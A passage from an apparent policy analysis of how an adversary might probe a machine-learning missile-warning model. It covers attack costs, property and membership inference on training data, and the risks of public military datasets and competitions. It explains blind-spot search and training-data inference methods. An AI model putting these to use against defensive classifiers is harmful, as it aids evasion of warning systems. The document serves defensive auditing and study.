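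An attacker can make fewer flagged queries by making more unflagged ones. Finding a boundary among 1,000 possible positions by repeated halving takes about ten queries, and the model will flag roughly half of them. The attacker could instead start on the safe side and move one position at a time, which might take hundreds of queries, but only the last would be flagged. Debenedetti and colleagues used this principle to cut flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 7.3. For the HopSkipJump attack, the reduction required 350 to 1,400 times as many unflagged queries.

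Even the reduced query counts may be too high. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024) points out that a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. *Rewriting the Budget* (2025) offers a way to adapt attacks to any ratio between high-penalty and low-penalty queries, so an attacker can at least plan around the penalties.

In missile warning, a flagged query is a launch that the model recognizes as a missile. Unflagged queries are expensive too, because each one uses a rocket, so an adversary can't replace one recognized launch with hundreds of unrecognized ones. The defender expects ordinary tests on a familiar range, so having one recognized does the adversary little extra harm. The total number of launches is therefore a better guide to the cost of routine probing than the number flagged.

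An adversary that wanted to know how the model labels an attack would have to fly something that resembles one, which is far riskier than a launch that looks harmless. Even the Soviet training launches of March 1980 led to a threat assessment conference.

A successful probe can also be costly if the defender discovers the miss and repairs the blind spot. The formula for missile probes therefore needs another term:

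cost = N × c_launch + A × c_alarm + D × c_discovery

N is the number of launches, A is the number that alarm the defender, and D is the number of misses that the defender later discovers. For a state planning a surprise attack, c_discovery could be the largest of the three costs, because the state might lose the only blind spot it had found.

### What a few answers can establish

Ten yes-or-no answers can distinguish at most 2¹⁰, or 1,024, possibilities. To distinguish that many, the adversary must choose each question so that either answer rules out half the remaining possibilities. The CIA could have come close to this with its false aircraft, because it could rank them by size.

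Blind spots may have no such order. Suppose a launch has ten features that can each be present or absent, which makes 1,024 combinations, and the model misses only one of those combinations. Each detected launch rules out just one combination, so an adversary trying them in random order would need about 512 launches on average to find the blind spot.

Information theory expresses the difference in bits. If p is the chance of a miss, the average information in one answer is:

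H = −p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Learning whether a launch was detected gives the adversary one bit of information when a miss and a detection are equally likely. If the adversary expects one launch in ten to be missed, each result gives only 0.47 bits on average. Ten launches then provide at most 4.7 bits, enough to distinguish about 26 equally likely possibilities.

After finding a miss, the adversary would have to show that it wasn't a fluke. Suppose it wants 95 percent confidence that the model misses a certain kind of launch at least 90 percent of the time. If the true rate were exactly 90 percent, the chance of n misses in a row would be 0.9ⁿ. This first falls below 5 percent at n = 29, so the adversary needs 29 straight misses. If the model detects exactly one launch, the adversary needs 46 launches in total. Establishing a miss rate of at least 99 percent with the same confidence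 takes 299 straight misses.

The stricter standard matters for a salvo. If the model's errors are independent, a miss rate of 90 percent gives a 35 percent chance that it misses all ten missiles in a salvo of ten, while a miss rate of 99 percent gives a 90 percent chance. For an adversary that needed to hide all ten, 29 successful tests would hardly be enough.

An adversary with good prior evidence could manage with fewer probes. Suppose it had somehow narrowed the model's miss rate for this kind of launch to two equally likely values, 99 percent and 10 percent. Two straight misses would then make it 99 percent sure of the higher rate. But this works only if it was right to rule out the rates in between. A model that missed 70 percent of such launches would also miss two in a row about half the time. The figures of 29 and 299 avoid that risk because they don't depend on any prior assumption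 about the rate.

Real test programs vary greatly in size. The US Air Force usually test-launches its Minuteman III intercontinental missile three or four times a year. According to the Pentagon's 2022 report on China's military, China launched about 135 ballistic missiles for testing and training in 2021, more than the rest of the world combined outside war zones. The next table shows how long each program would take to produce various numbers of probes. The two query counts are for a single ImageNet picture and serve only as a comparison of scale.

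| Goal | Launches or queries | At 4 a year | At 135 a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Establish a 90 percent miss rate | 29 | 7 years | 11 weeks |
| Establish a 99 percent miss rate | 299 | 75 years | 2.2 years |
| Match RayS on ImageNet | 328 | 82 years | 2.4 years |
| Match HopSkipJump on ImageNet | 1,752 | 438 years | 13 years |

The times in the last column are too short. The Chinese total covers ballistic missiles of every range, and crews launch many of them for practice. A state could achieve those times only if every launch tested the same suspected blind spot. For intercontinental missiles, the column for four launches a year is probably more realistic.

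### What missile tests lack

The image experiments let the attacker choose any input, such as a blend of a cat image and a dog image in any proportion. Nobody can build a rocket that is an arbitrary mix of space launcher and intercontinental missile, because engineers can vary only some features of a launch and the rocket still has to fly.

Unlike an image attacker, though, a missile designer doesn't have to make changes that people can't see, and larger changes fool models more easily. Shukla and colleagues raised their success rate against ResNet50 from 20 to 67 percent by increasing the permitted L2 distance from 5 to 20. If a designer can make large changes to a feature that matters to the model, the image studies may overstate the number of probes needed.

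The experiments also assume that an attacker can repeat a probe exactly. A model normally gives the same label every time it receives the same image file, but two launches of the same missile will differ in weather, sunlight and the satellite's viewing angle. Decision-based attacks work close to the boundary between labels, where such differences are most likely to change the label. If one answer in ten is wrong as a result, the chance of getting ten correct answers in a row is 35 percent. Even with the best possible error correction, ten answers could then distinguish only about 40 possibilities on average, instead of 1,024. The attacker could also misread the defender's reactions, which would add more errors.

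In the laboratory, an attacker gets labels almost instantly. Park and colleagues note that some image systems can process more than 1,000 pictures a second, so an attacker could use up a large query budget very quickly. This speed matters because the attacker uses each answer to choose the next query. A state that fires ten missiles in one exercise has to choose all ten probes in advance. If it instead waits for evidence of how the defender labeled each missile before choosing the next probe, the program slows down further.

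Finally, the experimenters attack a model that stays the same. If SciTec put a retrained warning model in each of the four software deliveries it promised within 24 months, an adversary testing four missiles a year would get about two launches against each version. Its 29 launches would span more than 14 versions, so a run of misses would no longer be evidence about any one model.

Some blind spots could survive these updates. Retraining can remove a mistake if developers have gathered the missing examples, but it is much less likely to help where nobody has any, as with a real nuclear attack. An adversary with only a few launches would therefore do better to work out which examples the developers lack and test similar cases than to search at random.

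## Estimating what is already known of the training data

A foreign adversary knows part of a warning model's training distribution before it probes the model, because some of the training examples are recordings of its own missiles. It cannot see the simulated examples or how the developers labeled and weighted the real ones, so it would have to guess these or infer them from the model's outputs. Keeping the outputs secret makes them harder to infer, but the adversary still has what it learned from its own missile tests.

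### The adversary's tests as the defender's data

The United States has collected recordings of foreign missile tests since the 1950s. *Starting to Crack a Hard Target* (David, 2020) describes a radar that the US Air Force built at Diyarbakir, Turkey, in 1955 to watch the Soviet missile range at Kapustin Yar. By March 1964 the radar had tracked more than 500 launches. In 1956 it tracked at least 22 missiles, and all but one flew between 480 and 740 nautical miles. The next year it recorded the first two-stage vehicles known to have flown from the range, as well as a new missile that flew 950 nautical miles. If the Americans had trained a classifier on the 1956 recordings, it would have had no examples of either. The Soviet engineers preparing the new flights could have known about this gap before the Americans did.

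The adversary also has better labels for these launches than the defender. A test missile radios measurements such as acceleration and engine pressure to its own ground stations, and a listener who intercepts these signals can learn much about its design. David notes that most nations now apparently encrypt them. Encryption makes the missile harder to simulate in conditions the defender has never recorded, although satellites can still see the plume.

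A state can shape the defender's data by choosing what and where to test. If it always launches from the same few sites, the real examples will all share those sites' geography and typical weather. It can also keep a missile or countermeasure out of its test program, but then it can't be sure that the missile or countermeasure works. Even then, the gap is only in the real examples, and the defender may fill it with simulations if it has good intelligence.

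Such intelligence can be badly wrong. Until the early 1950s, the West's only sources on the Soviet missile program were people who had fled or returned to West Germany, including German scientists who had worked on Soviet missiles. According to David, none of the missiles the Germans worked on entered service, and the Soviets ran a separate program that the Germans never saw. A simulation based on what these sources said would have modeled the wrong missiles.

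The adversary can't be certain which of its tests the defender used to train its model. American intelligence missed the first Soviet intercontinental missile tests. Today's infrared satellites make a complete miss less likely, but developers may still discard a poor recording or give it little weight.

### Conditioning by repetition

An adversary can also repeat a harmless activity until the defender expects it. Egypt did this before it and Syria attacked Israel on October 6, 1973. In the preceding months, Egypt repeatedly moved forces to the Suez Canal for exercises and called up reservists, then sent them home. Israel raised its alert and mobilized some forces that spring, at considerable expense, and no attack came. When Egypt began another large exercise on October 1, Israeli military intelligence judged war unlikely. Egypt released some reservists two days before the attack.

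Repetition only partly explains Israel's mistake. The official Israeli inquiry, the Agranat Commission, blamed intelligence officers for clinging to the belief that Egypt would not fight until it had weapons that could strike deep inside Israel. The deception failed at the last moment, when a well-placed spy warned Israel the night before the attack. Israel began a general mobilization the next morning, too late to have its reserves in place. Egypt had conditioned the analysts who watched its army, but the spy's warning didn't depend on how they interpreted troop movements.

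Repetition could affect a warning model through its training data. Suppose the developers have *a* simulated attacks that resemble a certain kind of launch and *h* recordings of harmless launches that resemble it equally closely. If they give every example the same weight, the model's score for an attack will be roughly:

s = a / (a + h)

With 40 simulated attacks and ten harmless launches, the score is 0.8. After 90 more harmless launches it falls to 0.29, so a system with a threshold of 0.5 would stop reporting that kind of launch as an attack. But developers can prevent this by adding simulated attacks or changing the weights, which costs them far less than 90 launches cost the adversary. Conditioning therefore works mainly against a defender who lets the number of recordings determine the score.

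Repetition also has opposite effects on detection and discrimination. Each additional launch gives a detection model another example of a real plume, so it should get better at noticing that type of missile. Only a discrimination model could learn that such launches are harmless. Even then, a feature that crews or designers treat as decisive may outweigh repetition. The Soviet training launches of March 1980 were of a familiar kind, but one missile's predicted impact area still prompted a threat assessment conference.

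### Telling two training sets apart

To learn about the rest of the training data, an adversary would have to infer it from the model. Suri and Evans (2021), in *Formalizing and Estimating Distribution Inference Risks*, define distribution inference, also called property inference, as a game. The attacker names two candidate distributions, such as one in which 20 percent of the launches took place under cloud and another in which 50 percent did. The trainer secretly picks one at random, draws a dataset from it and trains a model. The attacker then examines the model and says which distribution the trainer used. The attacker's advantage is:

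advantage = | Pr(answers 1 when 1 is true) − Pr(answers 1 when 0 is true) |

An attacker who guesses at random has an advantage of zero, and one who is right 75 percent of the time has an advantage of 0.5.

Ateniese and colleagues first described the threat in 2013. They trained many models, called shadow models, on data with and without a certain property. They then trained another classifier to tell from a model's parameters whether its training data had that property. This method let them work out the accents of the speakers whose recordings had trained a speech recognition system. Ganju and colleagues later extended the approach to neural networks, according to *SoK* (2025), a survey of attacks on training data.

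Early results overstated how well these attacks work. Ganju and colleagues reported 97 percent accuracy in telling whether women made up 38 or 65 percent of the census records used to train an income classifier. Suri and Evans nearly reproduced that figure, but accuracy fell to 62 percent when they gave the attacker and the trainer separate records and kept the size of the datasets and the mix of labels the same. The original attack had apparently detected other differences between the datasets.

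With these stricter rules, Suri and Evans measured how far apart two distributions had to be for their best attack to reach 75 percent accuracy. The gap had to be 50 percentage points for the share of women in the data behind an income classifier or a smile detector, and 60 points for the share of white people in the census data. A model that estimated age from X-rays of hands leaked much more, and a gap of 20 points in the share of girls and women was enough.

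They also converted each result into the number of training records an attacker would have to see to do equally well. For most of their two-way tests, this was fewer than two. An adversary whose spy stole a handful of random training examples would learn more about the mix than it would from most of these attacks.

### What labels reveal

Later attacks were stronger. In *Dissecting Distribution Inference*, Suri, Lu and colleagues (2022) trained shadow models on each candidate distribution and checked which group's outputs were more like the target model's. They compared a training set in which half the records had a certain property with others in which the share ranged from none to all. The table shows the average accuracy, where guessing would score 50 percent.

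| Model's task | Property inferred | With scores | Labels only | Labels only, ten queries per test case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predict income from census data | Share of women | 82.5% | 77.3% | 80.5% |
| Detect smiles in photos | Share of women | 85.3% | 77.8% | 79.3% |
| Predict sex from hand X-rays | Share below an age limit | 99.8% | 96.3% | 97.1% |

Seeing only labels reduced the attacker's accuracy surprisingly little. The attacker also didn't need many shadow models. The researchers normally trained 50 for each distribution, but with five, and with access to scores, accuracy was still at least 73 percent on these tasks. Choosing the wrong type of model reduced accuracy more. On the census data, accuracy averaged 87 percent when the attacker's models had a similar learning capacity to the target model and 73 percent when they didn't.

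Scores can reveal more than the overall mix of the training data. In the Sandia slide presentation *Adversarial Machine Learning*, Philip Kegelmeyer (2023) gives the example of a system that tells friendly vehicles from enemy ones. If it returns a score for every class, an attacker may be able to recover sensitive training images of enemy vehicles. Returning only a label such as "enemy tank" protects the images, but the operator then can't see whether that label scored close to certainty or whether "bus full of children" also received some weight. In 2026, the Defense Innovation Unit requested alerts with confidence scores. This favors the operator, which is reasonable as long as outsiders never see the scores.

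The strongest recent results come from language models, which generate text as well as classify it. In *Can We Infer Confidential Properties of Training Data from LLMs?*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2025) trained such models on conversations between patients and doctors, then estimated what share of the patients were female. When a model had learned to reproduce whole conversations, 500 generated samples were enough to bring the average error below two percentage points. When it had learned to write only the doctors' answers, shadow models gave better estimates than generated samples, but the error rose from about 7 points to 20 if the shadow models were built from a different base model than the target's. A warning model returns a label, so an adversary couldn't generate samples from it, and a wrong guess about how the developers built it could increase the error of shadow models just as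 much.

A model's owner can also mislead attackers who use this method. In *Alignment Defends LLMs from Property Inference Attacks*, Huang, Yadav and colleagues (2026) retrained language models so that their outputs suggested a false share of training examples with a given property, without changing the original training data.

### Asking whether one case was in the data

Adversaries looking for a gap may care less about what percentage of the training data a kind of launch made up than about whether it was there at all. *Black-Box Privacy Attacks on Shared Representations in Multitask Learning* (2025) calls testing for this a property existence attack, a version of the two-distribution game in which one candidate contains no such cases. The attack should be easiest when the other candidate contains many of them. A dozen simulated launches in a large training set would be hard to tell from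 none.

An attacker can use membership inference to estimate whether a particular record was in the training data. A model's labels tend to be harder to change for records it was trained on, so the attacker can add noise to a record and see how easily its label changes. *Label-Only Membership Inference Attacks* (2020) reports that this method came within four percentage points of attacks that used the model's confidence scores, but it took 10,000 queries.

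Researchers have since cut the number of queries sharply. Peng, Roh and colleagues (2024), in *OSLO*, estimated that earlier label-only attacks needed about 6,000 queries per record, and reduced this to one. They use surrogate models to alter a record so that the target should label it differently only if the original wasn't in its training data. *LoMime* (2026) instead uses one set of queries to copy the target, then attacks the copy. Copying took about as many queries as testing 1 percent of the training records individually, and the results were within one percentage point of those from attacking the target directly.

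Privacy researchers worry about membership inference because a record may describe a person. *How Worrying Are Privacy Attacks Against Machine Learning?* (2025) argues that property inference poses little privacy risk, since it reveals only something general about the data. For missile warning, property inference is the greater concern because the general makeup of the data could point to a gap, while an adversary gains little from confirming that the defender recorded one particular test.

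Simulated data would also make it harder to tell whether a particular record was in the training data. Developers who repeatedly make slight changes to a simulated launch create families of nearly identical records. *Near-Duplicate Families Break Exact-Record Membership Inference* (2026) finds that such families can reduce an attack on an exact record almost to guesswork, though it offers an explanation of the effect, not a guarantee of security. An adversary might still learn that the training data included the family.

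### Inference or an educated guess

These attacks fit missile warning poorly because they rely on many labels, and an adversary gets only a few, which are late and uncertain. Suppose a model recognizes 90 percent of a certain kind of launch if it trained on examples of it and 60 percent if it didn't. An adversary that saw every label correctly would need about 20 launches to tell the two cases apart with 95 percent accuracy. If the lack of examples lowered recognition only to 80 percent, the adversary would need about 130 launches.

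An adversary that could see those 20 labels would hardly need to know about the training data, because it would already have measured how often the model misses that kind of launch. Distribution inference would be useful mainly if the adversary could use harmless launches to learn about attacks it dared not test. Shadow models might make that possible in principle, since changing the training mix can also alter a model's outputs on other inputs.

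But the adversary would need suitable data for its shadow models. Suri and colleagues, like nearly everyone in the field, assume that the attacker has data matching the underlying distribution, but they concede that this is a strong assumption and often unlikely to hold. *Membership Inference Attacks for Unseen Classes* (2025) explains that shadow models have to solve the same learning problem as the target, so they perform worse when the attacker has no data on a whole class. It finds that a method that learns to tell members from nonmembers directly from the target's scores works better in that case. A foreign state has excellent data on its own missiles but not on the defender's simulations of them, and it would be unlikely to see any of the target's scores.

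The adversary also has to propose sensible candidates, because the game only shows which of two distributions is the better match, even if both are wrong. An adversary that knew enough to propose the right pair would already have learned much about the training data by ordinary analysis.

An adversary can start estimating the training data from physics, which determines what the defender's sensors can record. Space launches and many missile tests are public, so the adversary can list the kinds of launch those sensors could have recorded. The defender's budget limits how many other kinds it could simulate well, since each needs engineers, computing time and intelligence about the missile.

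Suppose this reasoning makes an adversary 80 percent sure that the developers had no examples of a certain kind of launch. A statistical attack that is right 75 percent of the time would raise that to 92 percent if its result agreed and lower it to 57 percent if its result disagreed. An adversary who started from even odds would be only 75 percent sure after the same attack. In this example, the educated guess is more informative than the attack, and it requires no launches. But there is no public record of how accurate such guesses are, and an analyst's 80 percent could easily be overconfident. The developers can also reason the same way with better information and fill the gaps they find. The guesses most likely to be right concern gaps that the defender knows about but can't fill, such as the lack of data on a real nuclear attack.

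*SoK* notes that researchers have improved property inference by adding a small amount of "poisoned" data to the training set. A state whose test launches end up in the defender's data might, in theory, make inference more practical in a similar way. It would still need to see the model's outputs afterward and trust that the developers had used the launches as it expected.

### From a gap to a blind spot

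Even with the complete training distribution, an adversary wouldn't know where the model fails. The model may recognize a kind of launch that is missing from the training data because it resembles one that is included. It may also fail on a well-represented kind if it has learned an accidental pattern, such as a link between cloud and harmless launches. Training also starts from random numbers, so two models trained on the same data can give different outputs for inputs unlike any in that data.

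A model does not always score higher on data that resembles its training data. In one experiment, Suri and Evans compared income classifiers trained on census data that included no white people with others whose training data were 87 percent white. Their simplest attack measured a model's accuracy on fresh data with each mix and guessed that it had trained on the mix where it scored higher. This was right 50.1 percent of the time, no better than chance. A second attack, which used the attacker's own models to learn what accuracy to expect, was right 92 percent of the time. Leaving out white people had changed the models' accuracy measurably, but it hadn't made them reliably worse on the mix that included white people.

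Missiles could behave differently, because income probably depends on education and age in similar ways across groups, while a missile with an unfamiliar engine might look much less like anything in the training data. Still, if an adversary correctly identified ten kinds of launch missing from the training data, the model might recognize eight of them anyway. An adversary that then picked one of the ten at random for an attack would have a one in five chance of choosing a blind spot.

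## Auditing public datasets and competitions

An adversary trying to estimate a warning model's training data can also study what defense organizations publish. Military laboratories release labeled images and hold competitions to get outside researchers to work on their recognition problems. The images seldom come from systems in service, but outsiders may still learn from them how military developers collect data, simulate data they lack, and decide whether a model is good enough.

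To audit a release, an assessor lists what it contains, works out what else a reader could infer, and estimates how much that would help an attacker. The table lists four American releases that make good test cases, none of which concerns missile launches.

| Release | Publisher | Contents | Images |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSTAR, 1990s | DARPA and the Air Force Research Laboratory | Ten types of vehicle, nearly all military | Airborne radar, 0.3-meter resolution, from all sides |
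| SAMPLE, 2019 | Air Force Research Laboratory | 1,345 pairs of simulated and measured images of ten types of military vehicle | Radar, 0.3-meter resolution, from a 70-degree arc |
| xView, 2018 | Defense Innovation Unit Experimental and the National Geospatial-Intelligence Agency | More than a million objects in 60 classes | Commercial satellite photos, 0.3-meter resolution |
| Aerial-view challenges, yearly since 2021 | Air Force Research Laboratory | Ten types of civilian vehicle, with 285,772 training pairs in 2021 | Small radar and visible-light images of the same vehicles |

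### Measured radar images

A synthetic aperture radar flies past a scene and combines the echoes it collects into one detailed picture, by day or night and in any weather. MSTAR (Moving and Stationary Target Acquisition and Recognition) is a set of such pictures for developing programs that recognize vehicles. The Air Force Research Laboratory's public data site, *Available Data*, offers it alongside 20 other sets. *Benchmarking Deep Learning Classifiers for SAR Automatic Target Recognition* (2023) explains that organizations seldom release radar images of targets because the data are sensitive and hard to acquire.

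Anyone who downloads MSTAR learns which vehicles the Americans wanted to recognize. Nine of the ten types are Soviet designs, such as the T-72 tank, and the other is a bulldozer. *SAIPAS* (2025), a study of physical attacks on radar recognition, reports that the MSTAR radar worked in the X band, sent and received horizontally polarized waves, and viewed the vehicles at four incidence angles.

A capable rival could have learned much of this anyway. Anyone who intercepts a radar's signals can measure its frequency, as the ferret crews did, and the Soviet Union knew what its own tanks looked like. The same details would be more sensitive in recordings from an infrared warning satellite, which emits no radar signal to intercept. Published recordings might be an adversary's best evidence of the sensor's wavelength band, noise and frame rate.

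Outsiders can also see some of what MSTAR lacks. According to *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset with Salsa to Train ATR Models* (2026), it includes vehicle variants for only two classes, the BMP-2 and the T-72. A classifier trained on it could learn the quirks of the specific vehicles in the other classes and then fail to recognize vehicles of the same type with different equipment. However, military developers may have filled this gap in the public set with data they did not release.

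### How the Laboratory simulates what it lacks

*The Synthetic and Measured Paired and Labeled Experiment (SAMPLE) Dataset* describes a dataset that pairs each real radar image with a simulated one of the same vehicle from the same angle, and explains why its makers built it. Flying a radar is so expensive that MSTAR, by then more than 20 years old, was still the leading research dataset. Developers therefore need simulated images, but a network trained only on them does far worse on real ones. The makers hoped that other researchers would help close this gap.

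They started with the MSTAR program's computer models of the vehicles and corrected errors in them. They then compared each model with photographs and reports from the original flights, and moved its doors, hatches and equipment to match. The radar's wavelength is about 3 centimeters, so even small parts affect the radar image. Software then calculated how a radar pulse would bounce off the model, using approximations because an exact calculation would take too much computing. Finally, they formed the image with the same collection settings, pixel spacing and processing method as in MSTAR.

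The makers of SAMPLE also list the simplifications in their simulation. The simulated ground is flat, evenly rough and empty, while real ground has slopes, rocks and plants. The simulated vehicles have no dents, dirt or manufacturing variation. An adversary might find this list more useful than the images, because it describes how the simulated training data differ from the real world. If a laboratory published a similar list for the simulator used to train a warning model, an adversary could use it to decide where to look for blind spots. The adversary would still have to find out which simplifications affect the model's labels, and the makers of SAMPLE think a good classifier would learn to ignore the background.

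*Soft Segmented Randomization* (2024) reports that speckle, the grainy noise typical of radar images, is noticeably different in SAMPLE's simulated images than in the real ones because the simulated background is uniform. *Robust SAR ATR on MSTAR with Deep Learning Models* (2022) points out that SAMPLE's makers shifted the real images to center each vehicle exactly as in its simulated twin, which nobody could do without a matching pair. *Fast Generation of Representative Synthetic Dataset* adds that vehicles met in operations may differ considerably from the models. Tests on SAMPLE therefore probably overstate how well simulated training data would work in the field.

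A second release can also reveal what the first left out. SAMPLE's real images come from the MSTAR collection, but its five American vehicle types, including the M1 tank, are not in the public MSTAR set. A reader who compares the two lists can tell that the Americans recorded more vehicles in the 1990s than they first released. The public version of SAMPLE is also incomplete, because the Laboratory reserves the full set for US agencies and their contractors. An adversary that found a gap in the public portion could not assume that the full set had the same gap.

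### Labeling rules and baseline failures in xView

The sensor details in xView revealed little, because the images came from WorldView-3, a commercial satellite. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (2022) describes the dataset as meant to encourage new solutions for national security and disaster response. In *xView*, Lam, Kuzma and colleagues (2018) give four technical aims: recognizing small objects, learning from uneven numbers of examples, handling more classes, and telling similar types apart. A rival could also read these aims as a list of what the government thought existing software did badly.

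Lam and colleagues took the coordinates of mines, ports, airfields and similar places from open databases, then looked for satellite images that contained the objects they wanted. Annotators drew a box around every object that was at least about 20 percent visible. Training normally treats anything outside the boxes as background, so a detector could learn to ignore objects that are mostly hidden. The annotation rule is sensible, but it may create a blind spot, and an adversary who read it would have a good first guess at what the detector misses.

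The researchers also published the failures of a standard detector they trained on xView. They scored it by mean average precision, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls when the detector misses objects or reports ones that aren't there. The best version scored 0.26 overall, but every version scored below 0.01 for pickup trucks and for huts and tents, although the set has more than a thousand examples of each. A reader would not have predicted these failures from the number of examples alone. Small cars were the second most common class, but the detector found them less reliably than some rarer objects that were larger or had plainer surroundings.

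*Evaluation and Analysis of Deep Neural Transformers and Convolutional Neural Networks* (2025) notes that the competition's organizers withheld part of the data as a test set. This stops teams from tuning their models to the answers and keeps some examples from an adversary, though the withheld examples presumably resemble the published ones.

### Scores and winners in the aerial-view challenges

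In the Laboratory's challenges, teams train on paired radar and visible-light images and then classify vehicles the model hasn't seen. *NTIRE 2021 Multi-modal Aerial View Object Classification Challenge* (Liu, Inkawhich and colleagues, 2021) describes the aim as finding algorithms that combine two sensors with different weaknesses. Visible-light cameras need light, while radar works in the dark but resolves less detail. In 2021, one track gave teams only radar images at test time and the other gave them both types.

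The first competition scored entries only on accuracy. The organizers' simple model, an older network called AlexNet, got 16 percent right on radar images and 19 percent on pairs. The winners reached 35 and 47 percent. The radar winners reported that they chose ResNet, a standard image network, over another network that had done better on their own test images but slightly worse on the organizers' hidden ones.

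By 2024 the organizers also wanted models that could recognize when they were out of their depth. Low, Nina and colleagues (2024), in *Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge*, describe a test with 2,000 vehicles from the ten training classes and 2,000 objects from outside them. Each model had to give a label and a credibility score, which should be low for unfamiliar objects. The organizers combined the results as follows:

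score = 0.75 × accuracy + 0.25 × AUC

AUC (area under the curve) is the chance that a randomly chosen familiar object gets a higher credibility score than a randomly chosen unfamiliar one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

The results are a reason to be careful with scoring rules. The winner had 38 percent accuracy and an AUC of 0.83. The fourth-place team was slightly more accurate, but its AUC was 0.24, so its model usually gave unfamiliar objects higher credibility scores than familiar ones. An AUC that far below chance may only mean that the team reversed its scores. The next four teams all had a perfect AUC but accuracy of about 10 percent or less, no better than guessing among ten classes. Models that couldn't tell a bus from a motorcycle are unlikely to have learned to recognize unfamiliar objects. They may have relied on some accidental difference between the two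 groups of test images.

The organizers had also begun taking the training and test images, which came from flights over Dayton, Ohio, from different parts of the area. The best accuracy was 39 percent, down from 63 percent for the previous year's best team, although Low and colleagues say that performance remained high. The images had changed too, so the new division may not explain the whole fall. Still, anyone could see from the published tables that such classifiers may depend heavily on familiar surroundings.

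Inkawhich, Thorp and colleagues (2025) write in *4th Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* that the organizers kept the same design in 2025 and again asked for progress on both accuracy and unfamiliar objects. Liu, Wang and Zhao (2025) report in *CSRN* that they won with 32 percent accuracy. Their system used a version of ResNet for radar and EfficientNet, another common network, for visible light, and they put the code online.

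### Infrared and missile warning in 2025 and 2026

The series has moved toward infrared. In a related competition, teams write software that converts one sensor's image into another's. The *Workshop Program* (2026) of PBVS, the conference workshop that hosts the series, lists the fourth edition of this competition alongside the fifth of the classification challenge. The organizers describe a dataset that includes matching color and infrared images, and PBVS says one use of the technique is to enlarge training sets.

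These aerial scenes are very different from rocket plumes, so an adversary would learn nothing from them about how a warning model labels a launch. It would learn that the Air Force is interested in using images from one sensor to generate training images for another. If the developers of a warning model did this, any systematic error in the translation would enter the model's training data.

Requests to industry about missile warning can reveal more than any of these pictures. For example, the Defense Innovation Unit's September 2026 solicitation disclosed what the new software must do and where existing tools fall short. An auditor should therefore review solicitations and press releases along with the data.

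### From proof of use to proof of harm

Foreign researchers use these releases. *Towards Assessing the Synthetic-to-Measured Adversarial Vulnerability of SAR ATR* (Peng, Peng and colleagues, 2024) comes from the National University of Defense Technology, which the Chinese military runs. The researchers used SAMPLE's simulated images to build surrogate detectors and its real images to train the models they attacked. They reasoned that an attacker can't get the defender's measurements but knows its own vehicles well enough to simulate them, which is close to the situation in missile warning. The attacks transferred, though about half as often as when they trained the surrogate on real images.

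SAMPLE was useful because it paired simulated images with real ones. The university could presumably have simulated tanks without American help, but the real images let its researchers measure how often an attack designed on simulated data works on a model trained on real data. Other releases have filled similar needs. *SAIPAS* used MSTAR for lack of a simulator that could handle a wide enough mix of materials, and the 2022 patch study trained detectors on xView.

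None of this proves harm. Peng and colleagues attacked models that they had trained themselves, and they present the method as a way for defenders to test their own systems. To show that a release had done damage, an auditor would need evidence that an attack works against a fielded model and that it would have worked less well without the release. The second condition can be written as a difference:

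added risk = P(success with the release) − P(success without it)

A public dataset could make almost no difference to rivals, even if hundreds of attack papers cite it, if they could have used something else. In RAND's image experiment, even the target's own training data improved an ignorant attacker's result by only 2 percentage points, and a public dataset that merely resembles that data would presumably add less. Such a dataset might still help an adversary looking for a gap. Public evidence can't show how much difference a release made, because a state that had used one successfully would have good reason to keep quiet.

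### The case for and against open competitions

Open competitions get a lot of work done for little money. CodaLab's *PBVS 2024 Multi-modal Aerial View Image Challenge* (2024), the competition's web page, lists a reward of $1,200. Low and colleagues report that 146 teams registered that year and 50 submitted valid final entries. The entrants also exposed weaknesses before the methods were in use. An organization that tests its models only in private might take years to discover that credibility scores can be higher when they should be lower, or that accuracy can fall in a new part of town.

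Some of that talent comes from rival countries. In 2021, teams from Northwestern Polytechnical University and Beihang University, both in China, took the first two places in the radar track, and a team from Xidian University, also in China, won the other track. But the organizers benefited too, because they considered a team for an award only if it submitted its code and a description of its method. They published summaries of the leading entries.

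Defenders of open competitions can also argue that public data may differ greatly from classified data. For example, knowing that a classifier confuses sedans with vans won't help an adversary hide a missile. But the same difference also weakens the case for competitions, since a method that works on sedans may not work on missile plumes. The more closely a public dataset resembles the secret one, the more it helps both the model's developers and their adversaries, so the hard decisions are about whether to release realistic data.

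The more serious objection is that popular datasets lead developers to make similar choices. In *SAR image dataset of military ground targets with multiple poses for ATR*, Belloni, Balleri and colleagues (2017) observed that researchers had evaluated most radar recognition algorithms on MSTAR, and *SAIPAS* still describes it as widely used in 2025. Leading teams in the aerial-view challenges have repeatedly started from the same few networks, often pretrained on ordinary photographs. If contractors do the same for a warning model, an adversary can guess which family of networks it belongs to and build a surrogate that resembles it more closely.

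Competitions can also encourage other habits that are wrong for missile warning. In 2021, sedans made up 82 percent of the training images but only 10 percent of the test images, so several leading teams rebalanced the classes. This suited a test with equal numbers of each vehicle, but in missile warning, false alarms vastly outnumber real events. A developer who balanced the classes without correcting the threshold afterward would get a model that overestimates the probability of an attack and raises far too many false alarms.

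On the evidence so far, competitions that use old or civilian data seem worth their modest risks. A public dataset that matched each simulated missile plume with a satellite recording would be much harder to justify, because it would give a rival the benefits of SAMPLE's pairing for missile warning sensors and targets.

### Questions to ask before release

An auditor should put these questions to the people who made the dataset and to someone playing the adversary, because the makers may no longer notice their own assumptions.

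1. What mistakes could a reader predict from the classes, viewing conditions and instructions to annotators?
2. Could an adversary measure the sensor's properties in some other way? If not, can the publisher blur or remove them without ruining the data?
3. Does any model in service, or in development for service, share the simulator? If so, a list of its simplifications may need more protection than the images.
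4. What could someone learn by comparing this release with earlier ones, or with solicitations and press releases?
5. What does the scoring rule reveal? A rule that weighed missed launches against false alarms might disclose how the military itself sets the balance.
6. Might a winning entry go into service? Its authors may already have published the code, which would give an adversary a ready-made surrogate.
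7. Would a less revealing version do? The Air Force has approved a radar set built around 33 civilian vehicles, described in *Wide angle SAR data for target discrimination research*. Controlled distribution is another possibility. DSIAC, a Pentagon information center, has a large target database that is approved for public release, but it reserves the final decision on who receives a copy.
8. Who will watch how others use the data? The Air Force has done this at least once, in AFRL's *Publications involving the MSTAR Public Release Data* (2004). Such a list can improve the next decision, but nobody can recall a dataset that others have already copied.

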